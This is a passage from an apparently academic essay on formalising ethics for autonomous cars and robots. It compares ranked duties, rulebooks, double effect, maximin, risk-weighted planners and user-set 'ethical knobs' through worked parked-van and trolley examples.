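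In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore separate checking that the machine follows its rules from checking that the rules are the right ones. They ran the first check on a robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and found that it broke the third law, on protecting itself, only when every other task broke the first or second. The second check involves working out the correct action in particular scenarios and confirming that the machine takes it. For this they returned to the low-fuel aircraft and added an empty field where landing would break no concern. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

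Their retelling labels the sites with the four general concerns. The road and the field with power lines each break only the duty not to damage property, so they are tied, although the original's finer ranks clearly favoured the road. A ranking can distinguish between options only if its concerns are specific enough to describe the difference.

### Rulebooks for cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more flexible kind of ranking, developed for the driverless cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Ethan's concerns have no scale of violation, but each rule in a rulebook is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome a score of zero if it complies and a higher score the more it violates the rule. A 45 km/h speed limit could score the time the car spends above 45. A rule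 against hitting people could score the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision at least slows down.

The rulebook also places the rules in an order of priority, which may be incomplete. One rule can outrank another, the two can be equal, or their order can be left undefined. An outcome *x* is at least as good as an outcome *y* under this condition:

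$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, wherever *x* does worse than *y*, it must do better on something more important.

If the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the comparison becomes lexicographic, and the car can use a method called minimum-violation planning. The planner builds a network of short possible movements and works out how much each complete path would violate each rule. It then picks the path that violates the top rule least, using each lower rule only to break ties. Suppose the top rule forbids collisions and the second forbids crossing the centre line. Three paths score (0, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0), where the first number is the collision score and the second is the seconds spent over the line. The planner picks (0, 1) because it avoids a collision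 and spends less time over the line than the other path that does. The car can also choose a path when none satisfies all the rules, because a rulebook treats no outcome as infeasible, only as more or less bad.

Censi and his colleagues tested the method on a forced choice. They gave the planner of a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by somebody else, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

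In the second version, the car crashes at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. One could defend this as a duty not to bring danger into a lane where people are driving properly. The reason could equally be to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, and nothing in the rulebook distinguishes the two.

### The doctrine of double effect

Some duties concern the way in which a harm comes about. The best-known account of them is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's view that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) gives four conditions under which an action with a harmful effect is acceptable:

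- The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The agent foresees the harm but does not intend it.
- The harm is not the means by which the agent achieves the good.
- There is a proportionate reason for accepting the harm.

In the parked-van case, swerving towards the cyclist seems permissible under the doctrine of double effect. Steering is neutral, nobody wants the cyclist hurt, and the swerve does not use her to save the pedestrian. Her risk is also lower than the pedestrian's, which might count as a proportionate reason. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley fails the third condition because it uses his body to stop the trolley. The doctrine therefore provides the constraint that a harm-minimising car lacks. But it only sorts actions into permissible and impermissible, so a machine would still need a way to choose among the permissible ones.

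The doctrine is harder to turn into software than it looks. Dennis and Fisher describe how they and their colleagues programmed it into Juno, a system for ethical reasoning, and used Juno to control a smart home. When a fire broke out at night, the house could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People could see to leave only with the lights on. The designers scored people being safe at +10 and the lights being on at −1, because they used electricity. Doing both scored +9 and was obviously the right choice.

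Juno forbade it. The program counted one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not have seen the way out and left for safety. The lights being on, a negative consequence, was therefore a means to a positive one. The third condition rules this out. As published, the simplified model also seems to break the second condition, because it lists the lights being on as an intended effect.

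The developers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative score, and the wasted power would not be what helps people escape. This is sensible for a light bulb, but the same reasoning could excuse almost anything. A defender of pushing the man off the bridge could say that his body stops the trolley and that his death is merely a further consequence. Foot noticed a difficulty of this kind in 1967. A designer who adopts the doctrine needs a rule for which effects are too closely connected to separate, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

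Dennis and Fisher also use this case to argue that a system can be faulty even if the people it affects have approved its values, though some researchers hold that such approval makes it correct. The values and causal links all looked reasonable, and many people would probably have approved them without seeing that the house would let its occupants burn. Testing whether the house evacuates in every fire, by day or night, would have exposed the fault.

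### Braking in the parked-van case

A car could also follow a simpler ranking that puts uninvolved people first. Suppose its gravest duty, at rank 3, is not to endanger anyone who was safe until the car changed course. The duty not to hit somebody already in its path is at rank 2, and the duty not to endanger its own passenger, who chose to travel in it, is at rank 1. The car therefore brakes in lane, which breaks the duty at rank 2, because swerving left would break the one at rank 3 and swerving right would break those at ranks 3 and 1.

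If the parked car were empty, swerving right would break only the duty to the passenger, so the vehicle would swerve and accept a risk of 0.04 to her. The ranking therefore leads to braking when every alternative shifts the danger to a bystander, but not in every case.

Supporters can say that cyclists and people in parked cars should be able to rely on not being endangered to save someone else. Braking in lane is also easy for other road users to predict. However, Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to aid does not support the ranking, because a car that hits the pedestrian injures him too, and her rule for the tram driver would have the car swerve left. The ranking is also stricter than the doctrine of double effect, which appears to allow the swerve. Supporters therefore need a separate argument that redirecting a danger is worse than letting it continue, and it must be strong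 enough to justify about 40 more deaths in every thousand encounters.

### Who sets the order

Changing which of two duties ranks higher can change what a machine does. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated trolley problems. In one, a robot can let a trolley kill five people, switch it to a track where it kills three, or push one person in front of it. If avoiding personal harm outranks minimising deaths, the robot should throw the switch, and three people die. If minimising deaths ranks higher, it should push the person, and only that person dies.

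None of the ranking systems is presented as deriving its order from ethical theory. In Ethan, the aircraft chooses its actions, but people supply the policy. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers. The only priority they regard as settled is that human safety comes first. Their cars used about 15 rules, but they estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from a default order, then swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the results fit human preferences as closely as possible.

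Drechsler and Plump respond to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a written order at least makes disagreement visible. Two institutions can run the same program with different priorities, and each can see what its choices imply. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, which may hide a moral judgment in a penalty for harsh braking, but it depends on good records. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that a rulebook settles priorities while the car is driving, but that designers must separately document the assumptions behind them. Without that record, a regulator could see that lane keeping outranks comfort but not why.

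### Duties that cannot be compared

Some pairs of duties have no obvious order. Dennis and her colleagues rank harm to animals above damage to property, but *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the same two duties as an example of a pair that a rulebook may leave unranked. Duties can also be left unranked when two situations overlap. Suppose one policy covers taxiing and another covers emergencies, and each ranks a different duty second. If an aircraft has an emergency while taxiing, the policies don't specify how to rank those two duties against each other. Ethan avoids this problem by assuming that the aircraft is in only one situation at a time.

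Incomparable duties are different from equally serious ones. If hitting a horse and hitting an expensive empty car were equally bad, hitting a slightly cheaper car would be less bad than hitting the horse. If the two duties are incomparable, they remain so even when the car is slightly cheaper.

An incomplete ranking of duties can still rule out options. Suppose the designers of the car in the parked-van case cannot agree whether protecting uninvolved people outranks protecting the pedestrian in its path, but agree that both outrank protecting the passenger. If the rules score options by risk of death, swerving right beats swerving left because it exposes an uninvolved person to a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.06, and the extra risk to the passenger falls under a less important rule. The rules therefore eliminate swerving left, the option with the least expected harm, but do not settle whether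 the car should brake or swerve right.

The car has to do something, however. Censi and colleagues expect developers to add priorities until the order is complete. Their example is a car that must either pass close to a stationary vehicle or cross the lane boundary to give it more room. The car stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the boundary if clearance does, and either seems acceptable. It is less acceptable for a manufacturer to complete the order this way when the choice is between a pedestrian and a person in a parked car. Drechsler and Plump would have the program report that its rules do not settle a tie, and then ask a person or apply some other criterion. A car with 0.8 s left has no time to ask anybody, so its designers have to choose the other criterion beforehand. A natural choice would be to keep to the current course, which would also prevent the dithering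 that Winfield saw in his rescue robot.

### Small risks of grave breaches

A strict ranking handles probability badly. Suppose the field in the low-fuel scenario is very large and has one walker at its far edge, so the chance of hitting her is one in a million. The planner still labels the field with a breach at rank 5, so the aircraft lands on the road even if doing so is certain to wreck it. It is hard to see why a tiny risk of a grave breach should always outweigh the certainty of a lesser one, and people do not live that way. Every car journey puts pedestrians at some small risk for convenience, so a car that gave absolute priority to avoiding that risk would never drive.

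Ethan partly avoids the objection because it uses its ranking only after its normal plans have run out. That keeps the aircraft flying but does not help with the walker. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand to what extent such concerns should be labelled with their severity and uncertainty.

Wongpiromsarn's version of the rulebook deals with the problem directly. The original formalism judges outcomes once they are known, whereas a planner has to choose a path without knowing how other people will react. Each rule therefore gets a measure of risk, $\rho_r$, and a tolerance, $\gamma_r$, and the score of a path $\tau$ is

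$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Any risk within the tolerance counts as zero, so less important rules can determine the choice. The measure of risk might be the average violation, the worst case, or something in between.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.001 chance that a pedestrian steps out and is hit at full speed. If it slows gently, the impact would be milder, but the chance of a collision rises to 0.01 because some pedestrians think the car is giving way. The violation score is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing. Slowing is therefore nearly eight times worse on average (1.75 against 0.225), but better in the worst case. The car could also remove the risk by braking hard to a stop or moving a metre out of its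 lane. With zero tolerance for collisions, it must do one of these whenever it passes people on a pavement. If the designers accept a collision probability of 0.001, it can drive on normally.

Choosing the tolerance is then a large part of the moral decision. In the parked-van case, suppose the car ignores risks to an uninvolved person up to some level and otherwise keeps the ranking that led it to brake. With a tolerance below 0.03, it still brakes. From 0.03 up to just under 0.06, it ignores the risk to the person in the parked car but still counts the risk to the cyclist, so it swerves right. At 0.06 or above, it ignores both risks and swerves left to spare its passenger. A tiny change at either boundary therefore moves the danger to somebody else. Tolerated risks also add up across a fleet.

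Steep weights avoid those sudden jumps. Rosen and colleagues convert a ranking into a weighted sum by choosing the smallest difference that should matter. With that difference set at 0.01, avoiding personal harm gets a weight of 200 and minimising deaths a weight of 1. A difference of one percentage point in the chance of causing personal harm then outweighs everything ranked below it, but saving enough lives can outweigh a difference of less than half a point.

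This brings the view close to a weighted version of harm minimisation. In the parked-van case, a car that counts risks to uninvolved people more than twice as heavily as other risks will brake, just as it would under the strict ranking. The two approaches give different results when the risk to the cyclist is very small. If swerving left put a risk of only 0.001 on the cyclist, a car that counted her risk double would swerve and spare the pedestrian a risk of 0.10. It would brake only if the weight exceeded 100. Under a strict ranking with no tolerance, the car would brake however small the cyclist's risk was.

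## Spreading risk fairly among people

A car's position in its lane affects who is at risk, even when no crash is imminent. Suppose a car is driving between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. Moving closer to the cyclist puts more of the risk on the cyclist, while moving closer to the lorry puts more of it on the car's own passenger, because the lorry is much heavier. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) takes this example from Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, and uses it to argue that driving software needs a principle for distributing risk in all traffic, with crashes as the extreme case. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a notice from the IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics that took part in the work, makes the same point about when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps.

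As an invented example, suppose that when the car is in the middle of the lane, the cyclist has an 8 in 10 million chance of dying in each encounter and the passenger has a 2 in 10 million chance. Moving 20 cm towards the lorry changes those chances to 6 and 5 in 10 million. Over 100 million encounters, 80 cyclists and 20 passengers would die if cars stayed in the middle, and 60 cyclists and 50 passengers would die if they moved over. A car that minimises expected harm stays in the middle, because 100 deaths are fewer than 110. Someone who thinks cyclists already bear too much of the danger would want it to move over.

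Hölzer points out that a system designed to reduce the number of crashes may still shift harm from people in vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists. Crash totals can hide this shift. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who are their customers. Bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles, are a precedent. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Union prohibited them because they increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. Such a ban is much easier to enforce than a rule governing differences of a few centimetres in lane position.

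The ethics of risk studies when one person may expose another to a danger that might never materialise. A ban on all such exposure would rule out driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that imposing a risk on somebody is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A cyclist can accept some danger from cars because she also relies on deliveries, taxis and ambulances, but she has much less reason to accept it from cars that protect their passengers by putting her in more danger.

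### Leben's algorithm and the worst-off rule

One possible fair principle comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben turned this into a method for collisions. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would accept if she did not know which of those people she was. Leben argues that she would compare the lowest chance of survival under each action and choose the action where it is highest, which is called the worst-off rule, or maximin.

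In the parked-van case, the highest risk of death that any one person faces is 0.10 if the car brakes, 0.06 if it swerves left and 0.04 if it swerves right. The car therefore swerves right, towards the parked car, although this causes about ten more deaths in every thousand encounters than swerving left.

A supporter can defend those ten deaths by comparing people's complaints one at a time. If the car swerves left, the cyclist can object that she bears a risk of 0.06 when another option would have put nobody above 0.04. If it swerves right, the passenger can object to her risk of 0.04, but sparing her would put a risk of at least 0.06 on somebody else. The person in the parked car has an even weaker objection. Nobody faces the combined risk of 0.07, so on this view nobody can complain of it. This view is close to Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses, but it gives a definite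 answer where he would have tossed a coin.

The rule can also fail to give an answer. In a trolley case where either one person or five people are certain to die, depending on the track, the highest individual risk is 1 whichever track the trolley takes. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that software using only this rule would have to choose at random. A common refinement, leximin, avoids this by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied. If the trolley takes the track with one person, the second-worst-off person is safe, so under leximin the software would send the trolley there.

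### Objections to the worst-off rule

Geoff Keeling challenged Leben's algorithm in 2018 with three thought experiments. Geisslinger and colleagues interpret the first as showing that the probability of survival is too crude a measure, because it does not separate an injury's likelihood from its severity. Suppose one action gives a person a 95% chance of surviving unhurt, and another gives her a 96% chance of surviving but she is certain to lose a leg. An algorithm that counts only survival picks the second. This fault in the measure is fairly easy to repair by scoring injuries as well as deaths.

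Keeling's second, more serious challenge is that the rule gives too much weight to the person who is worst off and no weight to everybody else. Suppose the parked car were a minibus with ten people in it, each facing a risk of 0.03. The highest individual risk from swerving right would still be the passenger's 0.04, so the car would still swerve right. It would now kill about 340 people in every thousand encounters, against 60 if it swerved towards the cyclist. Leximin would not help, because under it the risk to the second-worst-off matters only when the worst-off are tied.

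The rule is also difficult to derive from the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls in 1975 that a person with an equal chance of being anybody would choose whatever was best on average. In the parked-van case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would face an average risk of 0.025 if the car braked, 0.015 if it swerved left and 0.0175 if it swerved right. She would choose the swerve to the left, towards the cyclist, as a harm minimiser would.

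Rawls thought maximin reasonable only in unusual conditions, where the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society. A car choosing between swerves does have probabilities, even if rough ones. This seems a good reason to doubt Leben's argument for the worst-off rule. The argument from individual complaints does not depend on the veil of ignorance, so the objection does not apply to it, but it does not deal convincingly with the minibus case.

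### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, respond to such problems by combining several principles. Once their planner has estimated each road user's risk on every possible path, it sorts the paths by whether they meet certain conditions, one of which is a ceiling on risk. From the best available group it takes the path with the lowest cost, and it repeats the process at the next time step. In normal driving the cost includes comfort and progress as well as risk. When no path meets the conditions, only the risk part counts:

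$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Each *J* stands for one principle and each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose.

**Total risk.** The term $J_B$ is the average risk across the road users that the car has detected:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the risk to road user *i*. Used alone, this term amounts to minimising expected harm.

**Equal treatment.** The term $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users:

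$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

In the parked-van case, the term is 0.05 for braking, 0.03 for swerving left and 0.025 for swerving right, so by this measure the best option is the right swerve, which splits the danger between two people. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the term's obvious weakness. It ranks an option where two people are certain to die above one where the first is safe and the second has a 1% chance of a trivial injury, because in the first option both people face the same harm.

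**Priority for the worst-off.** The term $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1:

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

The harm $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out the probability of a collision, which makes the term quite different from Leben's rule. Suppose one option gives a single person a 1% chance of the maximum harm and leaves everybody else safe, while another is certain to inflict a harm of 0.99 on that person and on a crowd. The second option is better under the planner's term, however large the crowd, because its greatest harm is 0.99 rather than 1. Under a rule that compared individual risks, the first would be better, because 0.01 is far below 0.99. In the parked-van case, where only deaths count, the greatest possible harm is 1 whichever way the car goes, so the term is the same for all three options.

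The responsibility term $J_R$ reduces the weight of risk to people who helped to create it. Each road user gets a share of responsibility $r_i$, from 0 to just below 1, and the planner subtracts that share of their risk. At exactly 1, the person's risk would drop out of the total.

The planner can assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could lawfully reach, and a person who causes a collision outside that area bears some responsibility. The second is bringing a heavy, fast machine onto the road, which gives all motorised road users a small share. The third is having had room to avoid the collision. Road users who did, such as a driver who runs into the car in front, bear more responsibility.

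This term could decide the parked-van case. If the car considers only total risk and treats the pedestrian as responsible for stepping out, the risk from braking counts as 0.10(1 − *r*). When *r* is above 0.4, that risk is lower than the cyclist's 0.06, so the car brakes in lane. Many people would agree that the cyclist should not suffer for the pedestrian's mistake, but the pedestrian might be a small child or might be running from an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that carelessness differs from running for one's life, and accept that a planner will have only limited information about such circumstances.

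A motion planner can be given a maximum acceptable risk, which it exceeds only if it has no better option. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) shows the effect on a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when there is no limit on risk, but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one in ten million, even though it has no specific rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, because with a horizon of one second instead of two, it cannot properly assess the danger before it starts to overtake.

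The ceiling can't decide between the options in the parked-van case, because they all carry far more risk than a regulator would accept for ordinary driving. It also applies to each manoeuvre separately. Suppose cars overtake a cyclist 5,000 times a year, each time with a permitted one-in-100,000 risk of seriously injuring her. Her chance of serious injury over the year is then roughly one in twenty, even though no car exceeded the limit. A fair ceiling would need to account for how often the same people face the same danger.

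### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not respond to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the combined planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, with about the same risk to its own car.

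Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from an online survey and ran each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, with each person's harm on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
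| Worst-off term only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No account of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish planner, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to its own car rose slightly, and harm to people in other vehicles rose from 3.16 to 4.23. These last two figures come from subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to all other road users.

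These results support counting other people's risk, but they give much weaker support for the fairness terms. The planner based only on total risk already reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists to 1.58, and its overall total was lower than the combined planner's. Equal treatment alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it left the car's own passengers much worse off.

Used alone, the worst-off term produced nearly as much harm as ignoring risk, and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. This is probably because the term depends on how bad a crash would be but not on how likely it is, so a planner using it may accept a likely minor crash to avoid an unlikely major one. Leben's rule would not necessarily share this fault, because a person's chance of survival already depends on how likely the crash is.

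Small differences in the table deserve little weight because, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, there were few accidents to analyse. The fixed paths also cause odd results. When Geisslinger added the risk ceiling to the combined planner, a ceiling of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter ceiling of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. He suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes in the simulation because the traffic behind never reacts.

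### Whether the principles belong together

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose microcar case appears earlier, criticised the planner in a published comment. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Paulo and Kirchmair objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

The objection about context partly applies to the worst-off term. Geisslinger and colleagues describe maximin as a strategy for situations where nobody knows the probabilities, yet much of what their planner does is estimate probabilities, which this one term then leaves out. They might reply that a car's estimates are unreliable and that ignoring them is a useful safeguard, but the simulation results make that hard to believe, at least for the term in its present form.

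The principles do conflict. Geisslinger found scenarios where the paths favoured by different principles were more than 10 m apart after two seconds. He defends combining them because no single principle is adequate. The original trolley case shows why, since total risk is the only one of the three main terms that distinguishes killing one person from killing five. If the trolley would only injure the five, with a harm of 0.2 each, total risk is 1 on either track, but the other two terms both favour injuring the five over killing the one. A combination therefore gives an answer in both cases.

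Conflict between principles is not in itself a defect. Ross's duties also conflict, but he let their weights vary with the circumstances, whereas the planner uses weights fixed in advance. Combining the principles makes the absurd results of each one less severe only if the weights suit the case, and the principles don't determine what the weights should be. Geisslinger does not claim that the design is a perfect solution and offers it as a first suggestion for others to discuss.

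### Collective risk

A 2026 paper by Tolksdorf and colleagues criticizes the Munich planner on different grounds, arguing that it estimates everybody's risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in front. The planner has the automated car's exact intended path, so it may calculate a low risk, but the other driver has only just noticed the car and cannot tell what it will do next.

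Their own planner therefore calculates two risks for each encounter. The risk to the automated car depends on how well it can predict the other road user, and the risk to that road user depends on how well they can predict the car. In the simulations described earlier, the egoistic planner minimised the risk to the car, the altruistic planner minimised the risk to the other road user, and the collective planner minimised the average of the two.

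All three planners also try to make good progress. Few good models exist yet of what other people expect a car to do, so the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. This level makes no difference to the egoistic planner, so each scenario needed seven runs, one with that planner and three with each of the other two. Most of the scenarios, 547 in all, were at T-junctions.

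In one of those scenarios, the car had to turn left across traffic. The egoistic planner pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective planners stopped to let it pass. In another, a car with the collective planner had to merge into a line of vehicles. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other vehicles could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

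The collective planner improves how risk is estimated. Its collective cost is another version of total risk, because it counts the two sides equally and gives no priority to the person in most danger. In the parked-van case, it would swerve left, towards the cyclist. Someone who steps out while looking at a phone cannot predict the car at all, which is a reason for the collective planner to be more careful, whereas the Munich planner's responsibility term could give that person's safety less weight because they had been careless.

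### Choosing the weights

A simplified score for the parked-van case shows how much depends on the weights. Let total risk have weight *w* and the highest individual risk have weight 1 − *w*:

$$S = w \times \text{total risk} + (1-w) \times \text{highest individual risk}$$

Braking always scores 0.10 and swerving left always scores 0.06, because each option endangers only one person. Swerving right scores 0.07*w* + 0.04(1 − *w*), or 0.04 + 0.03*w*. The car takes the option with the lowest score.

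| Weight on total risk (*w*) | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.055 | Right |
| 2/3 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.064 | Left |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.070 | Left |

The car swerves right when *w* is below two-thirds and left when it is above. Two manufacturers could use the same sensors, estimates and principles but choose different weights, so that one's cars swerve towards the cyclist and the other's towards the parked car. Choosing the weights is therefore a moral decision, because the principle that a car should consider both total risk and the worst-off does not settle whom it should endanger.

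Details that look purely technical can have the same effect. The Munich planner uses average risk instead of total risk so that the result does not grow with the number of road users. If the simplified score did this for the four people in the parked-van case, the changeover would move from two-thirds to eight-ninths, and with *w* at 0.9 the car would swerve left. Suppose the car also detected 20 pedestrians on the pavement who were in no danger under any option. Averaging over 24 people would shrink the first part of the score, so the worst-off person would count for relatively more and the car would swerve right. There is no obvious moral reason why people who are safe either way should affect whether the car steers towards the cyclist.

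Geisslinger took his weights from the average answers of 247 people, mostly men and mostly from Germany, and treats the survey as a demonstration of a method. The weights were about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off term and 0.12 for equal treatment. If the simplified score used the first two in the same proportion, *w* would be about 0.61, which would narrowly favor swerving right. The answers varied widely, so the car might well have swerved left under many respondents' own weights.

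## Letting users or the public set the priorities

Geisslinger took his planner's weights from a survey, and some writers think that asking people is in principle the right way to settle such questions. Utilitarians, defenders of ranked duties and defenders of the worst-off rule know each other's arguments and still disagree about cases like the parked van. On this view, if reasonable people disagree this persistently, an engineer has no special authority to impose one answer on everybody else, and the authority has to come from the people who will bear the consequences.

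Each passenger could choose an ethics setting, an adjustable parameter that determines how the car weighs its passengers against other people. Alternatively, the public as a whole could choose one policy for every car.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with three positions. In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in the egoistic position it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In the impartial position, everybody counts equally and the car minimises deaths, with a default or a random choice if the numbers are equal. A passenger could change the setting for a particular journey, such as one with her child on board. If the car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger, it swerves unless the knob is in the egoistic position.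 If no passenger is in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1 as the weight of her own life, and other people's lives get a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the option with the lower score. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 risk of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 risk of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

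In the parked-van case, let the passenger's life have weight *w* and everyone else's weight 1. Braking then scores 0.10, swerving left scores 0.06, and swerving right scores 0.04*w* + 0.03. The car swerves right, towards the parked car, if *w* is below 0.75, and left, towards the cyclist, if it is above. It therefore swerves towards the cyclist for both an impartial passenger, with *w* at 1, and a completely selfish one. No setting makes the car brake, because the knob only changes the passenger's weight relative to other people's. Somebody other than the passenger has to decide whether the car may endanger a cyclist to save a pedestrian.

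In 2015, the philosopher Jason Millar argued for letting owners choose. As Contissa and colleagues report his argument, a technology can act as a moral proxy, carrying out a moral choice on somebody's behalf. Millar thinks users should keep responsibility for such choices and designers should build in options where they reasonably can. The argument is most convincing when the passenger is the one at risk. Someone who would rather die than have her car kill a child has a view about how to risk her own life, and a manufacturer that overrides it acts much like a doctor who operates without consent.

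Contissa and colleagues add practical reasons for letting users choose. If every car had to be impartial, many people might refuse to use one. If manufacturers chose, competition for customers would push them to protect passengers, putting pedestrians at greater risk.

However, the cyclist also bears the consequences and has no knob to set. If being affected by a decision gives someone authority over it, the passenger may accept extra risk for herself, but it is hard to see how her preference could entitle her to put more risk on somebody else. Contissa and colleagues recognise this problem. With *x* at 0.95, a car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. They doubt this would be lawful and would let each legal system decide how selfish a setting may be.

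### The argument for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that society should impose one setting on everyone. They thought free choice would most likely produce a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

In an invented example of the payoffs, Ann and Ben each own an automated car. Each car will face one forced choice, with its owner inside and the other person on foot in front of it. On the impartial setting, the car swerves and exposes its owner to a 0.02 risk of death. On the selfish setting, it goes straight and exposes the pedestrian to a 0.05 risk. The table shows each person's total risk across both encounters, rounded to two decimal places.

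| Ann's setting | Ben's setting | Ann's risk | Ben's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Selfish | Impartial | 0 | 0.07 |
| Impartial | Selfish | 0.07 | 0 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ann lowers her own risk by 0.02 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both choose it and each faces a risk of 0.05, instead of the 0.02 they would face if both chose the impartial setting. Millions of strangers in traffic cannot make a deal to avoid this, though two neighbours might. A mandatory impartial setting would make both Ann and Ben safer, which is why Gogoll and Müller think it is in people's own interest to use cars that might sacrifice them.

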